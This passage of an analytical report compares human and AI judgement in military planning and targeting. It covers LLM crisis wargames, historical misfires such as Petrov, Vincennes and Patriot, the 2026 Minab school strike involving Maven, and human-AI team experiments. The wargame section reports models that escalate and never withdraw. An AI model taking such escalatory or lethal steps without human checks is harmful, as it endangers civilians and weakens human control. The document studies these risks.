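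Another language model graded the briefs, and the researchers compared its grades with those of four qualified planners on a sample of 190 items. The planners' agreement with one another was only 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They split two against two on 26 of the items. It is easier to judge whether a plan has enough fuel than whether a brief reflects an understanding of its mission, but this much disagreement is a reason to find out who judged the plans in DASH-3.

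### Language models in crisis wargames

Questions of national strategy often have no right answer, so researchers compare what models and people choose. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play a US–China crisis near Taiwan in 48 teams. The teams could recommend any of 21 actions over two moves. In the second move, they responded to an American AI weapon that had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models, all long since replaced, simulated teams in the same game.

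There was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With 48 human teams, the test could easily miss real differences. The weakest model, GPT-3.5, resembled the experts most, so the resemblance can't be a measure of strategic skill.

All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically. Lamparth and colleagues wrote that the models *can* be more aggressive than people, and in the first move the models tended to avoid striking first. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) oversimplifies the study by summarising it as finding models "significantly more aggressive" than people.

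The models were poor at imitating disagreement. Lamparth and colleagues told them to simulate teams made up entirely of pacifists or of "aggressive sociopaths", but the models' choices didn't change significantly. The researchers say the simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony". A commander would have learned little by asking such a model for the case against a plan.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six newer models with groups of American MBA students, who are not experts. The exercises covered the Middle East, the Arctic, Taiwan and a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second.

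The menus had three to six options each, so picking at random would produce agreement of between 17 and 33 percent. By the second round, the models were no better than chance at predicting the students' choices. Part of the fall occurred because the wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement, had only one round and so raised only the first-round figure. The researchers also didn't report how often two groups of students would agree with each other. If students often disagree too, we can't learn much about machines from the low figures. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round.

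Other wargames have tested language models without human players. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five models played through a 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions. All five escalated at first, in no predictable pattern. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports that in Payne's more recent simulation of nuclear crises, models sometimes reduced their violence under pressure but never made concessions or withdrew. Human leaders sometimes do, as when Khrushchev removed Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. But without people in the same simulation, it is hard to know whether the lack of retreat came from the models or from the game's design.

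*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* also cites a study in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions. Teams of experts would also disagree with each other, but the danger with software is that an officer may see only one answer and not realise that a second run would have recommended something else.

### A valid plan for the wrong target

The evidence supports using software to generate and check options once people have defined the problem and prepared the data. The case for leaving problem definition and data preparation to people is weaker than it looks, because it relies on what the models left out, without measurements showing that people do this work well. The wargames don't support letting a model decide whether to escalate, because they measure how closely models resemble people rather than the quality of their decisions.

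These trials don't show whether people or machines are better at identifying targets. DASH-2 tested how well they could find the best weapon against a target that someone had already identified. If the target list wrongly describes a school as a command post, a program can choose a suitable weapon, route and tanker, and the judges could still count the plan as valid. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the software in the May 2026 trial also helped to "identify and categorize potential entities", which comes closer to target identification, but the Air Force hasn't published how often it was right. Until target identification is reliable, better planning software will also make attacks on wrongly identified targets faster and more likely to succeed.

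## What do real lethal errors and near misses show?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles destroyed a primary school that a military database still listed as part of a naval base. The mistake was in the choice of target, so better planning software would not have prevented it. In three older cases, neither people nor machines were consistently better at catching such errors. In 1983 a Soviet officer rejected a false missile warning from a computer. In 1988 the crew of a US cruiser misread correct data from their own equipment and shot down an airliner. In 2003 US Patriot crews relied on wrong classifications and shot down friendly aircraft. In both the cruiser and school cases, the decisive fact was already on record but either didn't reach the people in charge or didn't change their minds.

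### A false missile warning

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer displayed a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way. He correctly told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

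The satellites detected rockets by the heat of their exhaust. The designers had chosen orbits from which a rising missile would normally stand out against dark space, but that night the sun, the clouds and a satellite lined up in a way the designers hadn't allowed for. The software used only this one kind of evidence and had no rule for judging whether an attack of that size was plausible.

Petrov made that judgement himself. He told David Hoffman of The Washington Post in 1999 that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He expected a real American attack to involve far more, so under the odds rule the warning was weak evidence of an attack. He also knew that the system was new and didn't fully trust it. Ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches, but that meant less at first, because missiles would have needed several more minutes to come into view.

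This is a real example of the improvisation that Fitts's group credited to people, but Petrov was far from certain, and later put the chance that the warning was real at about 50%. His main assumption could also have been wrong, since an attacker who wanted to destroy command centres first might start with a few missiles. He told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and believed anyone else on that shift would have raised the alarm. If so, the typical officer would have made the wrong call. Nearly all the details come from Petrov's recollections years later, and his report may not have been decisive, because Soviet leaders could have waited for radar confirmation.

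### An airliner mistaken for a fighter

Expectations helped Petrov but misled the crew of the USS Vincennes. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles, had followed the airliner correctly. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the official US inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's statements. The tapes recorded the aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them and transmitting a military code.

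The military code probably came from another aircraft. To read a plane's transponder, an operator placed a marker over the plane on the screen, but the marker didn't follow the plane automatically. Fogarty's team thought the operator had left the marker over the airport at Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft also used, and that a plane on the ground may have sent the reply. This was an association error like the one with the two lorries, but here a person made it, and an awkward display contributed.

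Fogarty attributed the reports of a descent to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously make the evidence fit the story they expect. The crew had reason to expect an attack, because they were in a gunfight with Iranian boats and knew that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. An officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, and Rogers acknowledged the remark, but the reports he heard afterwards pointed to a fighter.

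The captain of a nearby US frigate, the Sides, was tracking the same aircraft and judged that it wasn't a threat. He noted that it was giving off no radar signals and that F-14s had little known ability to attack ships. His judgement is a reason not to conclude from the Vincennes that people in general can't combine such evidence. But his ship wasn't in the gunfight, so the two crews worked under different conditions.

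Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, but the design left a simple calculation to people under fire. The large screens didn't show an aircraft's altitude, so an operator had to read the number from a small display and compare it with an earlier reading to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Software could have subtracted one number from the other and shown the result beside the track. After reviewing the inquiry, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended better altitude displays. Knowing that the plane was climbing would have removed one of the main reasons for thinking that an attack had begun, though it wouldn't have proved that the plane was civilian, since a fighter can also climb and transmit a civilian code.

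### Friendly aircraft classified as missiles

Patriot is an air-defence system whose software sorts radar tracks into aircraft and several kinds of missile. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misclassified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

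*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) is the Ministry of Defence's summary of a British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The board found that the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado met these criteria, and it also failed to answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a fault in the aircraft's equipment.

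The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise a false alarm, and it had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked wider information about which aircraft were flying where. They had the authority to hold fire but hardly any evidence to justify doing so.

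The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, explained in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) how errors too rare to show up in tests could still occur in war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days, and there were 60 Patriot units, so friendly aircraft may have come into view of a Patriot radar millions of times. If the software misclassified one in a million sightings, three million sightings would produce three errors on average. A test with 1,000 flights would almost certainly find none. The board recommended giving operators more control over engagements.

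John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for the US Army, doubts that this would be enough. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he writes that the Army had seen the software misclassify tracks in earlier tests, but neither fixed the problem nor prepared crews for it. The crews sat through long periods of boredom and then had to decide in a minute of panic. Hawley argues that a person in this position is a weak safeguard unless they have the expertise to know when the system is likely to be wrong. He bases this on long experience with the system and on the inquiries, not on an experiment with better-trained crews. But his argument fits the Tornado case well, because the crew's training had discouraged them from questioning the system.

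### What was known about the school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, a city in southern Iran, during an attack on a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Nobody had to make a split-second decision about the school. The most detailed account of the Pentagon's inquiry is Bloomberg's, which appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies mainly on anonymous officials who worked on the inquiry, so outsiders can't check most of what they said.

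The death toll is disputed. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and estimates a total of 157 to 168, according to the Associated Press article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. The prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Human Rights Watch (2026) noted in March that Iranian authorities had told The New York Times that at least 175 people died. News outlets also disagree about what Iranian state media reported. The Associated Press gives the state media figure of 168 as the total, while Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, gives it as the number of children, with 14 adults in addition. The Associated Press version fits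 the list of named victims much better.

The New York Times (2026) reported within two weeks that officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The school building had once belonged to the base. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, satellite images show a single compound in 2013 but a fence and a separate school entrance by 2016. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school operated openly, and Albergotti cites a Reuters finding that it appeared in Iranian business listings.

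At least one American analyst noticed the changes and, in 2019, recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the main target database. Accounts differ on how explicit the note was. Bloomberg's sources describe remarks about modifications to the site, while a US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. A letter published by the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) refers to a warning that the military should remove the site from the target list. The difference matters because a colleague who read the word "school" would not have had to work out what the building was from a remark about a new wall.

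In both cases, a person noticed something that the existing records did not explain, which defenders of human judgement say people do well. The information then failed to reach the people who needed it. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it, and its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old. These problems therefore predate the military's use of current AI tools.

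The school was also not a novel situation in the usual sense. It had been there for about a decade, and anyone with a recent photograph and the analyst's note could have recognised it without any special ability to adapt. It was unfamiliar only to people who relied on the old record. In this respect, Minab is better evidence about combining information than about novelty, because the decisive fact was missing from the calculation, like the playground in the example of the odds rule.

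### How the wrong record passed every review

The software may have warned commanders that their information was old. CNN's sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts on records that needed checking, and that senior commanders set the alerts aside for "expediency". Analysts hadn't updated every record before the war. They updated records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left many fixed sites unchecked, according to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*.

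That order of work is understandable, since a missile launcher can move in an hour and a building can't. But a building's use can change while its coordinates stay the same, so an old record of a fixed site looks more reliable than it is. The alerts may also have been too common to help much. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, so a large share of the records could have carried the same warning, and an alert on most targets wouldn't show reviewers which one had become a school. Commanders could have made the alerts more useful by agreeing beforehand that nobody could attack a site with an active alert until someone had looked at a recent image.

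Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, described the assault as nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. The officials who worked on the inquiry told Bloomberg that the order for such a large attack shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff used Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for planning and coordinating operations, to condense hours of work on the target list into several minutes.

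A basic check of every target might have taken only a few hours. Suppose 25 analysts each work 12 hours a day. They would need about a week to review 1,000 targets fully at two hours each, but less than four hours to compare each site with a recent image and a public map at five minutes each. These numbers are invented, and work on classified networks could take longer, but they suggest that even a very fast campaign could include a basic check. Unlike the captain of the Vincennes, the planners also weren't responding to an aircraft that might reach them in minutes. The United States had chosen when to attack and could have left doubtful sites for later, though doing so would have conflicted with its aim of paralysing Iran's forces before they could respond.

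Several groups normally review a target, including intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's findings, reports that confidence in the military classification remained high throughout. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 50 percent chance of noticing a mistake. If they check independently, at least one will notice it 97 percent of the time. If all five rely on the same database entry, the chance may be no better than with one reviewer.

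A more independent check might have come from Centcom's civilian-harm team, whose work includes mapping where civilians live and looking for ways to attack that endanger them less. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's staff cuts had reduced the team from ten people to one, and planners didn't involve it in reviewing the school. Such a review wasn't mandatory but had become routine. Bloomberg's sources weren't sure a review would have raised doubts about the site. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, told the Associated Press that the cuts also stopped one office's work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected places. He said people there already knew the lists were out of date.

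Another procedure, target vetting, checks the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting before the opening strikes of a campaign, but that it is still unclear whether Centcom used it. The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. In September, United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do this and that its failure "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, though their report isn't binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

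### Human error or overreliance on AI?

Early accounts blamed people. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. A week later, Albergotti quoted former officials and people familiar with the campaign who denied that AI was responsible. He wrote that the compound would have been on a list that staff had built over decades, whereas the military mainly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it could have compared the images or found the school on the internet.

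The officials who spoke to Bloomberg agreed about the outdated record but added that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven. Those staff expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials couldn't explain why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government was mainly responsible for the data, but that users often come to expect more of such tools than the contract promises.

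These accounts are largely compatible. People left the wrong classification in the database. If other people then skipped a check because they thought Maven had done it, they relied too much on the software, even though it worked as its contract required. Even if the program didn't malfunction, as Palantir says, users may not have understood which checks they had to do themselves. Palantir has an interest in blaming the data, and military officials may prefer to blame the software or political leaders' order to move quickly.

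CNN's report about the alerts is harder to reconcile with overreliance, because commanders relied on the software too little if they saw warnings and ignored them. CNN and Bloomberg may have been describing different people or different programs, since neither makes clear whether the alerts appeared in Maven itself. The two problems need different remedies. Staff who wrongly expect a program to check their data need a clear statement of what it checks, or a program that does the checks they expect. Better software alone wouldn't stop commanders from dismissing accurate warnings, so a rule would have to limit their power to do so.

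The public evidence also doesn't show that an AI model chose the school. The site went into Maven with its old classification, along with other possible targets, and was among those recommended for the first day. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes the site as part of an AI-generated list but also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Maven's accuracy at recognising objects, which Military Times discusses alongside Minab, is mostly irrelevant because the mistake came from a written classification, not from a program misreading a picture.

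Albergotti's claim that AI could have caught the error is plausible, but nobody has published a test of it. Investigators could give current software and human reviewers the pre-strike database, images and analysts' notes for a few hundred sites whose use is now known, then count how many schools each misses and how many real bases each wrongly flags. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether AI would have prevented the strike or relied on the same bad record.

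### What the Pentagon has published and changed

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Cohen reported that a general from outside Centcom led it and submitted the findings to Centcom in April. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth said in October that the report would not come out before the elections on 3 November. For months, officials had described the work as nearly complete, but the Pentagon still called the investigation ongoing. In late November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Atlantic, reported that officials had not disclosed the causes of the strike.

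A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the investigation's final report within 30 days of its completion. But the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was still open. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

The secrecy also limits what the rest of the military can learn. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites one of CNN's sources, who said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. But according to Cohen, Centcom let only a handful of officers see the interviews with the people involved, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used them to avoid similar errors. By early July Centcom also hadn't asked for the standard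 third stage of its damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official said the inquiry was meant to replace this stage. A soldier who learns to recognize a new kind of camouflage can tell others the same evening, but people can only share such lessons if their superiors allow it.

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have nevertheless made dozens of modifications to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg report. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Centcom has also added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened the procedure for refreshing planned targets before an attack. Straight Arrow News reports that it has refilled a handful of the civilian-harm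 posts.

A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new Maven functions had already caught some anomalies. No published data show how many mistakes the functions miss or how many of their warnings are false, and too many false warnings could lead commanders to ignore warnings again. Pentagon officials say that Maven can't correct the main intelligence databases. It may flag a wrong entry for one operation, but unless someone fixes the database, the same entry could mislead planners in the next operation.

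### Why cases can't settle the comparison

Investigators study disasters much more closely than successes. Suppose reviewers remove 40 civilian buildings from a list of 1,000 targets but miss one. The missed building may lead to an inquiry, hearings and a year of press coverage, while nobody outside the command hears about the other 40. Anyone who knew only about the disaster would think human review doesn't work, even though it caught 98 percent of the mistakes. Software's successes would be just as hard to see. Patriot left friendly aircraft alone perhaps millions of times in 2003, but the inquiries were about the ones it shot down.

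Correct human overrides are rarely recorded. Petrov's became famous, but the Soviet Union kept the incident secret for years, and by his own account his superiors reprimanded him for not keeping his logbook up to date during the alarm. If an officer rejects a strike on a school, there may be no record of it. Collecting more famous cases therefore wouldn't show how often people improve on a machine's recommendation.

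Hindsight also distorts the cases. The 2019 note seems decisive because we now know the building was a school. Intelligence tools may contain thousands of remarks about new walls and entrances, many at sites that are still military. If one in a hundred was about a civilian building, analysts would have to check about a hundred remarks to find it. That could still be well worth doing before a missile strike, but the actual proportion isn't public, and without it nobody can say how easy the error was to avoid.

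Comparing many strikes is more informative than studying one. Shabibi did this for the early use of AI in US targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after the US began using AI, but the number and kind of attacks may have changed at the same time, so AI may not have caused the increase. To separate these effects, researchers would need the number of strikes with and without AI, in similar places and against similar targets, including strikes that were called off.

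Civil aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots and controllers report near misses confidentially, before anyone dies. In its letter, Senator Tim Kaine's office asks what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target and what review follows. If the Pentagon recorded every such concern, including groundless ones, it could measure how often people catch a wrong target and how often they raise a false alarm.

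## Is a person working with a machine better than either alone?

In experiments, a person working with AI usually makes worse decisions than the stronger of the two would make alone, though people tend to decide better with AI than without it. Teams have done better when the person was the stronger partner, and perhaps when the two divided the work. Hardly any of the experiments involved soldiers, but they are still better evidence than a single failure such as the strike in Minab.

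### What a team has to get right

Complementarity means that a person and a machine together outperform whichever of them is better alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it for a particular task and set of cases, so a team that achieves it on clear images may not achieve it on foggy ones.

Suppose a person and a machine make the same 100 yes-or-no decisions. The person is right on 80 and the machine on 85, and both are wrong on 5. They must then both be right on 70, which leaves 25 decisions on which they disagree. The machine is right in 15 of those and the person in 10. If the person has the final say and never reverses an answer they share, then:

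team score = 70 + number of disagreements the person settles correctly

The team beats the machine only if the person correctly settles at least 16 of the 25 cases where the two disagree. Always siding with the machine gives 85 correct answers, choosing at random gives 82.5 on average, and choosing correctly every time gives 95.

The possible gain depends on how much the person's and the machine's mistakes overlap. If all 15 of the machine's mistakes were among the person's 20, they would disagree on only 5 decisions, and the machine would be right on all 5. Even choosing perfectly between their answers could not raise the team above 85 correct decisions. In the tests on distorted photographs, the mistakes of people and models overlapped only partly, so there is some room for improvement in target recognition.

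### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If individual scores typically vary by 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

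| Experiments | Combination compared with the better partner (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 |
| Person and AI had separate subtasks | +0.22 (could be chance) |

The combinations did much better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. This is the relevant comparison if law or policy forbids the software to decide by itself. In the invented example, the team has to settle only 11 of the 25 disagreements correctly to beat the person. But anyone who claims that adding a person makes an autonomous weapon more accurate has to show that the team is more accurate than the weapon's software alone.

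Two tasks in the review show how the result of working with an AI depends on how well people do alone. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. They identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, which is more than either scored alone.

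Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. But stubbornness could produce a similar pattern. Suppose people keep 90 percent of their right answers when the machine disagrees, but accept only 40 percent of its corrections. In the invented example, they would settle 15 disagreements correctly, 9 by keeping their own answer and 6 by accepting the machine's, and would only equal the machine. If the person were the stronger partner, with 85 right answers to the machine's 80, the same habits would settle 17.5 disagreements correctly on average. The team would score 87.5, more than either alone, even though the person was no better at knowing when to trust the machine.

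Either explanation is a problem for a person supervising a machine that keeps improving. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, the person made the final decision, as military policy usually requires for attacks. This arrangement lost accuracy where the AI performed better than the person, as it now does in many kinds of image recognition. But the results varied widely between experiments, so the averages can't predict how well a particular targeting system would perform.

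Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experimenters didn't test the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis leaves out papers that haven't passed peer review, so many of the models in it were probably out of date by the time it appeared.

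People and language models can still do better together than either does alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which people managed stock with advice from a standard algorithm and, in one condition, from a language model as well. Averaged over three versions of the task, the teams scored 0.534, compared with 0.484 for the better of the person or the language model, a gain of about 10 percent that is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the person and the model both had the algorithm's recommendation even when they worked "alone", so the experiment shows the value of adding a person to two programs.

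*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in 2021 Liu and colleagues tested human-AI teams on three difficult tasks, using examples unlike the AI's training data, and that the teams did no better than the AI alone. Defenders of human control might expect teams to do best in such novel situations, where the machine is weakest, but the little evidence available doesn't support this. Three tasks with old models can't settle the matter, though they are a reason not to assume that a person will make up for the machine's weakness just because the situation is new.

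### Radiologists who knew more than the AI

Targeting staff often know things that aren't in the picture, such as who used a building last year. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied a similar situation in medicine in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included doctors' notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. Five experienced chest specialists set the standard for a correct diagnosis.

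The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't significantly improve their average performance. Seeing the clinical history did help, reducing the average gap between the radiologists' stated probabilities and the specialists' verdict by 4 percent.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities closer to the AI's, reducing the average gap by 18 percent. The predictions improved their performance when the AI gave a disease a probability near zero but worsened it when the probability was in the middle range, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

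Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a modified version of the odds rule:

final odds = (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^b × (odds from the radiologist's own reading)^d

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have b and d both equal to 1. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much too little weight. A prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8. This mistake alone would have made the AI less useful but not harmful.

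The radiologists' second mistake, which caused the harm, was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This is like counting one informant's report twice, and it can even make someone revise a judgement in the wrong direction.

Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance at 60 percent, while the AI says 30 percent. If the radiologist treats the AI's figure as separate evidence, it is a reason to become more confident, because 30 percent is higher than the usual 10. The odds rule would raise the chance to 85 percent, or to 68 percent with the low weight that the radiologists gave the AI. But if the AI normally gives much higher figures for X-rays that look this suspicious, its 30 percent is a reason to be less confident. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating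 the AI's figure as separate evidence would shift the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5 percent of assessments, and in those cases the AI's predictions made the radiologists worse.

The specialists' verdict was a consensus rather than a confirmed diagnosis. The specialists had also seen the clinical histories, which probably favoured radiologists who had seen them too. The AI was an academic model from 2019 that read only images. A newer model might have been more accurate, but people might still have made the same mistakes when combining its predictions with their own. Combining the two perfectly would have brought only a modest gain by one measure, beating 86 percent of the radiologists, compared with 78 percent for the AI alone.

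An analyst and a program that work from the same satellite image have much the same information, so the analyst contributes most by knowing something that isn't in the image.

### Who follows bad advice?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, report one of the few experiments on this subject that use a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the wings and tail. After five practice rounds they judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. They answered first, and in most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively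 tested or as still in testing.

People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. The survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show whether learning about AI caused these differences. If it did, a brief introductory course could make soldiers trust AI more without making them much better at noticing its errors.

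"Background" also included how often people had used AI or heard about it, and these counted for more than knowledge. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the survey is better evidence about familiarity with AI than about expertise in it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. After adjustment for differences such as age, sex and background in AI, cadets followed the AI about 8 percent of the time when it was wrong, and civilians about 18 percent.

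Military training may explain the gap, but the cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly. The civilians identified 52 percent, which is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice. But the difference remained when Kahn and colleagues also adjusted for practice scores.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44 percent of trials and civilians in 45 percent, and concludes that people distrusted good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful, because the figure counts everyone who didn't switch. The paper describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and counts 516 of them for cadets. But four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so 236 cadets judging five easier aircraft each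 should have produced only about 524 trials with such advice in total, including those in which the AI agreed with them. Many of the "rejections" were therefore probably cadets who already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed.

More encouragingly, the cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

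Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets took part, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets and before chatbots became common. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The order of events also matters. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had to judge a classification the system had already made. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine cases including Army and Navy air defence and conclude that better design and procedures, as well as training, can reduce automation bias.

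The cadet experiment measured how people respond to advice, not whether people working with the AI were more accurate than the AI alone. The Air Force's DASH trials used military staff and real planning software, but the published figures don't show whether crews with the software did better than the software alone.

### Practice and the hard cases

These experiments lasted from minutes to a few months, whereas an operator may work with the same system for years. Bainbridge explained in 1983 why the effects could get worse over time. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including rare emergencies. People used to prepare for emergencies by doing the routine work, but the machine now does that work. Physical skills fade without use, and people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often and see the results.

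She also pointed out that the first supervisors of an automated system may do well because they learned the job by hand, while their successors will not have. If she is right, a trial with analysts who spent ten years reading images themselves will overestimate how well the next generation will supervise the same software. She concluded that the most reliable systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

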